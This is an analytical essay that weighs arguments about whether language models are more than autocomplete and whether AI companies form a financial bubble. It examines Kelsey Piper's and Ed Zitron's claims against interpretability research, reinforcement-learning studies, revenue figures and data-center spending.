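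In work that Alexander describes, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a plain case of next-token prediction. To predict the break correctly, a model has to track how many characters are already in the line. Claude represents this count as a position on a helix in six dimensions, and compares it with the width of the line by what amounts to rotating one helix against another. Giving every possible count its own dimension would take about a hundred dimensions, and putting them all on a single scale would be too imprecise.

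The best-known evidence that language models plan comes from Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. They found the word "rabbit" active inside the network before Claude had written any of the second line, and the finished line ended with it. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that didn't rhyme. So the model had picked the last word first and chosen the earlier words to reach it. This is only one line ahead, but a program that only looked up which word usually follows the last one couldn't plan that far.

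### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

The same reader's second point, that nearly everything is already in the base model, is harder to dismiss. Piper thinks "almost all of the intelligent behavior" we see from AI comes from work done after the base model. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues tested something close to this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

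The arithmetic makes this less strange than it sounds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise the success rate on that problem to 60%, but lower it to zero on a few other problems by making the model's answers less varied. The trained model would then be far better on the first attempt and slightly worse over 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions its base model could already find.

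Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed. In *ProRL* (2025) they trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Both groups used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is still uncertain how much reinforcement learning adds to those. I would not give either stage all the credit, but the first group's result suggests that Piper gives post-training too much.

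It doesn't help Harper, though, because if a base model can already find correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, then learning to predict text teaches a system far more than "autocomplete" implies. The improvement on the first attempt also matters to users, since a person who can't tell which of 256 answers is right gets very little from knowing that one of them is.

### Claude as a smart, motivated person

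Piper's second argument is about what the models do, regardless of how companies train them. When she began the article, she didn't have GPT-2 on her laptop. She told Claude what she needed in a few casual sentences and had GPT-2 running within five minutes. In another tab, Claude was modifying the video game Pathfinder: Wrath of the Righteous for her. They had added three dozen minor characters and fixed some dialogue that annoyed her. Then the game crashed as she left some caves. She told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found it, read the message and changed the code, and the game worked when she played through again.

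This is one user's good experience. The reader who had defended Harper reported that Claude added a major feature to a program, but with bugs so subtle that using Claude saved no time. Piper's project also suited the model because crashes are easy to notice and error messages help identify what went wrong.

From such cases, Piper concluded that the best way to predict Claude on almost any computer task is to expect "what a very smart, very motivated human would do." The Argument published another reader who found this hyperbolic. The reader said that Claude couldn't really operate software with a graphical interface and that Anthropic was still advertising more than 100 engineering jobs.

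Somebody has to decide what Claude should build, so the need for human engineers doesn't show that Claude is a bad engineer. Claude's trouble with graphical interfaces is a better counterexample, because a very smart person who can repair a game's code can also click through its menus. The same reader wouldn't trust Claude with software outside its training data without extensive documentation and close guidance.

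Piper acknowledged that writing looks like an exception to the rule. AI systems don't yet write as well as some journalists, she said, but a smart friend who rarely writes would turn in an opinion piece with the same faults. That defense makes the rule harder to test, because whenever Claude does badly at something, one can say that a smart person without the right experience would too.

Piper's rule can also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, in a form that a computer can check. Very smart, very motivated people had left all 68 unsolved. Astra isn't Claude, but anyone applying the rule to it would have expected it to solve none.

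"Jagged Intelligence," the title of computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, is a better description of this pattern than Piper's or Harper's. Mitchell credits AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and major improvements in weather prediction. Someone who expects Claude to behave like a smart person will still predict it much better than someone who expects autocomplete. But if the reader was right about Claude's weakness with graphical interfaces, someone who also took that weakness into account would have predicted it better still, and Piper's "than if you do anything else" was too strong.

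### Bender and Hanna have not moved

Bender still rejects the whole picture, as does the sociologist Alex Hanna, her co-author on the 2025 book *The AI Con*. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*, they call the technology behind chatbots "a parlor trick." They say that understanding language is a social process and involves much more than decoding words. In their view, the trick works because readers supply the meaning and then credit the program with it. In January 2026, Bender argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. In her slides from this year, she says AI is spreading because of enormous investment, "not because of tech advances."

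The point about the term could be right however capable the products are. But the parlor trick claim is meant to explain why the products seem capable, and it can't explain a computer-checked proof. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on a reader's generous interpretation. Piper's game is a more modest example, since whether it crashes outside the caves doesn't depend on interpretation either.

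Bender and Hanna have a stronger case when it comes to the people Harper was writing about. When a chatbot tells a grieving user that it is sorry, no program can check whether that is true, and the user may well be reading all the sympathy into it. The chatbot's skill at repairing video games doesn't show whether it cares about the user. Piper leaves open whether Claude is conscious, and says only that critics who mean consciousness should argue about that and stop "mumbling about token prediction."

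## Ed Zitron and the claim that AI is a bubble

Ed Zitron has said since March 2024 that customers won't pay enough for AI chatbots. This matters to anyone lending money for a data center, whether or not chatbots understand anything. In her April 2026 reply for The Argument, Piper used the dot-com crash as her model of a bubble and admitted that in 2024 she thought AI companies might fail like Pets.com. In her view, GPT-4 was exciting mainly for what it suggested about later models, and she could easily imagine bankruptcies if larger models had disappointed.

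Zitron told Jon Bateman on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that his interest began when OpenAI fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He also works in public relations and, according to a Wired profile excerpted by Longreads (2025), earns part of his living by getting attention for AI companies. When asked on the radio program On the Media how he could be so certain of a collapse, he replied, "I feel it in my soul."

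### From weak demand to fraud

Zitron's argument in 2024 was about business. He quoted companies that had told shareholders AI was adding nothing to their revenue, and he argued that the tools would have to get far better to pay for themselves, which he didn't expect. That summer he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked," and "isn't getting much more efficient." In an essay that RSS Parrot relayed in July, he praised a 31-page Goldman Sachs report that asked whether companies were spending too much on AI for too little benefit.

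Piper accepts most of this reasoning, including that OpenAI would have run out of investors' money if its models hadn't improved quickly. But the models did improve, so the conclusion no longer follows.

By 2026, she says, Zitron had begun accusing the companies of inventing their revenue. He compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. He wrote that he had no proof but would bet that OpenAI counts free usage as sales. He also asked how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December 2025 to between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion in April. The only innocent explanation he offered was an "industry-wide token-burning psychosis." Piper notes that he never considered whether customers were paying because they found the product useful.

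Piper calls Zitron's turn to alleging fraud "basically an admission" that he can no longer make the economic case. Her conclusion was premature, because he returned to economic arguments that summer with better evidence than he had in 2024.

### Checking Piper's numbers

Zitron was wrong about efficiency. Piper writes that output of GPT-4's quality costs about a thousandth of what it did when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which is about a tenfold drop each year for three years. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of equal performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year, so Piper's figure looks cautious.

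OpenAI's spending on inference, the computation needed to run models for users, still quadrupled in 2025 to $8.4 billion, according to Dubach. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 40% to 33%. Customers had moved to newer models and used them more. Falling prices also don't prove that costs are falling if investors cover the difference. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that these subsidies will end. AI will keep getting cheaper per unit, but customers will have to spend more in total for the companies to make a profit.

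Piper reports that about 30% of Fortune 500 companies have a contract with a leading AI startup, and that Amazon's customer service bot now runs on Claude. A contract may cover only a trial in one department, so revenue is better evidence of business use. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 31 that it was taking in $2 billion a month, more than 40% of it from businesses. Business revenue of over $800 million a month is hard to reconcile with Zitron's complaint that he can't find businesses doing anything with AI.

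Piper also says more than half of Americans use chatbots at least weekly. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users worldwide and just over 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in 18 paid.

Piper makes clear that the $2 billion is OpenAI's own number. It is consistent with an earlier figure from OpenAI's chief financial officer, who put annualized revenue (a recent month multiplied by twelve) above $20 billion in 2025, or about $1.7 billion a month (Fortune, 2026). Both figures come from the company Zitron accuses, but by June he was relying on similar ones. In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, he reported that OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.04 billion. He can't cite that revenue as evidence that OpenAI is doing badly and also claim that OpenAI made it up.

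A similar check supports Anthropic's growth. If monthly revenue rose at a steady rate from $700 million in December to $2.4 billion in April, the total for January to March would be about $4 billion. In the same June essay, Zitron cites $4.8 billion for that quarter, which is more than was needed for the growth he found unbelievable. But Where's Your Ed At's *Why Are We Still Doing This?* quotes a court filing from March 2026 in which Anthropic's finance chief put revenue at more than $5 billion and spending on training and inference at more than $10 billion.

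### How much is coding worth?

Piper thinks AI is mostly useful for coding, and she measures that market by wages. About 1.9 million Americans worked as software developers, testers and quality analysts in 2024, at a median salary of about $130,000:

1.9 million × $130,000 ≈ $247 billion a year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives almost the same inputs, 1,895,500 jobs and $131,450. The result shows that even a modest improvement in programmers' work is worth a lot of money, but not how much an AI company can charge for it. If AI made programmers 20% more productive and its makers collected a third of the gain, they would earn about $16 billion a year, less than OpenAI was already making from all its products. Piper's calculation also leaves out programmers abroad and the possibility that people may want much more software if it gets cheaper.

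In his June essay, Zitron estimates that the $1 trillion of AI chips Nvidia expects to sell would need $435 billion a year in revenue from renting out computing power. But his inputs, about 30 gigawatts at what must be $12 million per megawatt, multiply to $360 billion. Either figure is larger than the total wages of American programmers. Piper herself says that coding alone probably can't justify the planned build-out unless AI keeps improving.

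Piper's claim that AI makes programmers more productive in 2026 has less support than she implies. She complains that Zitron cites old studies of weaker models. The best known comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. In 2025, it found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed it had sped them up by 20%. In February 2026, METR estimated in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. By the time Piper wrote, the evidence supported her claim more than it had in 2025, but it didn't establish a large effect.

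Counting the hours AI saves also leaves out the damage it does later. In *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (March 2026), Zitron cites an internal Amazon review that identified the company's AI tool Q as a main contributor to an incident in which nearly 120,000 orders were lost. He describes companies that reward engineers for how much AI they use, regardless of what they produce with it. Where companies do this, heavy spending on AI is poor evidence that it is worth the money, and Piper's argument from paying customers is weaker.

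### The bear case Piper would have preferred

Piper doesn't think the companies are safe investments. She thinks a skeptic should start with *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis from Epoch AI, which does business with OpenAI and Anthropic. The analysis estimates what OpenAI earned and spent while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for each model, so the estimate covers all its products over those four months.

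| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Running the models | 4 |
| Staff, excluding research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, offices and administration | 0.2 |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | 5 |

After paying for computation, OpenAI kept about $2 billion, or $0.5 billion a month. At that rate it would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion, but it replaced GPT-5 after four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

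Piper summarizes this as OpenAI making money on serving GPT-5 but not enough to repay its development. The first half of that summary is generous, because once Sevilla and colleagues include staff and marketing, they find that OpenAI roughly breaks even, with a central estimate of a 5% loss. A revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft increases that loss. The $5 billion figure is also just one of several reasonable choices, since nobody can say exactly how much earlier research went into GPT-5 or how much will help its successors.

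Even so, the analysis undermines one of Zitron's main claims. He had found people using $1,000 to $2,000 worth of computation in a week on a $200-a-month subscription, and concluded that OpenAI had no real business. Piper compares them to the biggest eaters at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, who cost the owner money while the average diner doesn't. The average is what matters here:

profit = customers × average margin per customer − fixed costs.

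A company with a positive margin can grow until it covers its fixed costs, but growing with a negative margin bankrupts it sooner. Obsolete argues that OpenAI's figures refute Zitron's claim that the company loses money on the typical customer, and that his later insistence on counting training costs is a different argument.

Training costs are still a serious problem because they don't stay fixed. Each company has to keep developing new models to avoid losing customers to the others, and each new model shortens the time its rivals have to earn back their money. Piper asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic are each waiting for the other to run out of cash. She adds that both could fail if Google takes a lasting lead or somebody releases an equally good open model. She says Zitron can't make this argument because he won't admit that any part of the business is profitable.

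### Two customers

Zitron made his strongest case around the start of August 2026, in *The AI Demand Bubble*. He doesn't mention Piper, but he makes the kind of argument about revenue that she demands. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had just reported rapid growth in their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, and newspapers took this as proof that AI was paying off. Zitron replied that most of the AI revenue came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors' money to pay their bills.

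He relied on estimates from bank analysts. Barclays estimated that the two companies would supply $23.1 billion of Amazon's $31.6 billion in AI revenue in 2026, or 73%. Wells Fargo estimated their share of Microsoft's AI revenue at 70% or more. UBS expected the two to provide 28% of all Google Cloud revenue in 2026 and 49% in 2027.

Zitron says the two companies account for at least 70% of Google's AI revenue, but this is his own inference. UBS expected them to spend $35.6 billion on Google's computing power in 2026, and expected Vertex, the service through which Google sells access to AI models, to bring in $28.3 billion. The companies' spending is about 56% of those two amounts combined. Just before publication, Zitron also found a UBS estimate of 59% for Amazon, which he printed, saying it didn't change his view.

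Zitron can defend the higher figures by pointing out that Google's Vertex and its Amazon equivalent sell Anthropic's models. But that defense weakens his larger claim that demand for AI "doesn't really exist" unless the cloud companies pay for it. A bank that rents Claude through Google is spending its own money because it wants Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic also pass money from their own customers on to the cloud companies, so a cloud business with two big customers can indirectly be getting money from millions of people.

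Zitron reports that OpenAI spent $17.2 billion on Microsoft's cloud in 2025. OpenAI's customers paid it about $13 billion, which would have covered only three quarters of that bill even if all of it had gone to Microsoft. Investors had to pay the rest, and some of those investors are cloud companies themselves. By Zitron's count, Amazon has put $50 billion into OpenAI and Google $10 billion into Anthropic in 2026, and part of that money will return to them as cloud revenue. He is right that this makes the cloud companies' growth look healthier than it is.

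Piper and Zitron disagree most about what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic failed. Piper thinks the owners of the data centers could do very well by running open models for the same users, though she wonders how much of their capacity is tied to particular companies. The analysts' estimates suggest that a great deal of it is. Zitron rejects any comparison with the recovery after the dot-com crash. He says chips will cost as much to run in five years as they do now, and nobody will have easy venture capital to pay for running them. His argument depends on demand staying near its present level. If people could run a model as good as Claude for the price of the electricity, many more would probably find a use for it.

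### Too much building, or too little

Piper's favorite example of Zitron's carelessness is that he says AI companies are building far too many data centers and also that they aren't building them. Each claim may be true, she writes, but they "plainly cut against each other," because a smaller build-out means less unsold capacity. She suggests he could have defended the theory that local opponents of data centers saved the companies from their own mistakes.

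In his March essay, Zitron reported that developers had announced 241 gigawatts of American data centers and were working on only a third of them. He estimated that about 3 gigawatts came into operation in North America in 2025. He then misread a source and claimed that only 5 gigawatts were really under construction anywhere. The research firm he cites was counting only projects due to open in 2026.

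Zitron also answered Piper's objection a month before she made it. He wrote that if the companies finish the delayed buildings all at once, there will be "a massive supply glut," and the chips inside will be two or three years old. Interest also adds up during the delay. He estimates that American buyers received about $135 billion of Nvidia hardware in a year and installed about $90 billion of it. A company that has bought chips must pay for them even if it has no building to put them in. Delays can therefore increase the losses even if they reduce the glut, as Piper says they do.

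### Zitron's record

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu checked predictions that had come due. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company." Meta's revenue grew 22% the next year, to $201 billion. He said Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. He also thought the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, implying it wouldn't fetch even $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion.

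Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, read the original posts, and threw out the predictions that couldn't turn out false. The sample wasn't random, and Luu expected the article to contain errors. But Luu also left out a prediction that Zitron's critics like to quote, that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron had actually said that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. The audit is a good reason to distrust Zitron's confidence. It has less bearing on his August essay, where the estimates come from Barclays, UBS and Wells Fargo.

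In Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, Nick Heer wrote that Piper's frustration was "entirely earned" but that she shouldn't have accepted Zitron's description of himself as a skeptic. He argued that a skeptic asks questions in good faith and changes their view to fit the answers, whereas Zitron's thinking is now closer to conspiracy theory. Zitron did include the UBS estimate for Amazon, which a conspiracy theorist would probably have left out, but a skeptic by Heer's definition would have done more with it.

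### OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2026

One of Piper's readers accused her of moving the goalposts. The reader wrote that AI was supposed to cure cancer and make the economy grow by 20% a year, and that now she was boasting that Claude was worth more than $100 a month to her. Piper had made no such promises in her article, and in her debate with Demsas a few weeks later she took the skeptical side on whether AI can cure cancer. But the reader also asked what good her $100 was "if as a society we're paying far more than we get back," which Piper can't answer from her experience as a customer.

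In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. In October, Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* put the figure at about $50 billion. According to its sources, someone had reached the earlier figure by counting sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, which made revenue look 40% higher. This isn't the fraud Zitron alleged, but it supports his distrust of headline numbers. It also fits neither of the options Piper offered, that the figures were honest or that someone had committed a crime.

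The lower figure is about twice the $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, that OpenAI was reporting when Piper wrote. It barely changed in the two months to the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in December in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. It also reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

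Two flat months may mean very little, but other companies have already committed money on the assumption that growth will continue. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. If only half of it were for AI, spread over ten years, it would come to $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's annualized revenue.

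The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned in June that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment. Zitron quoted the warning as vindication. Such a downturn could happen even if none of the companies lied about their revenue and AI is useful.
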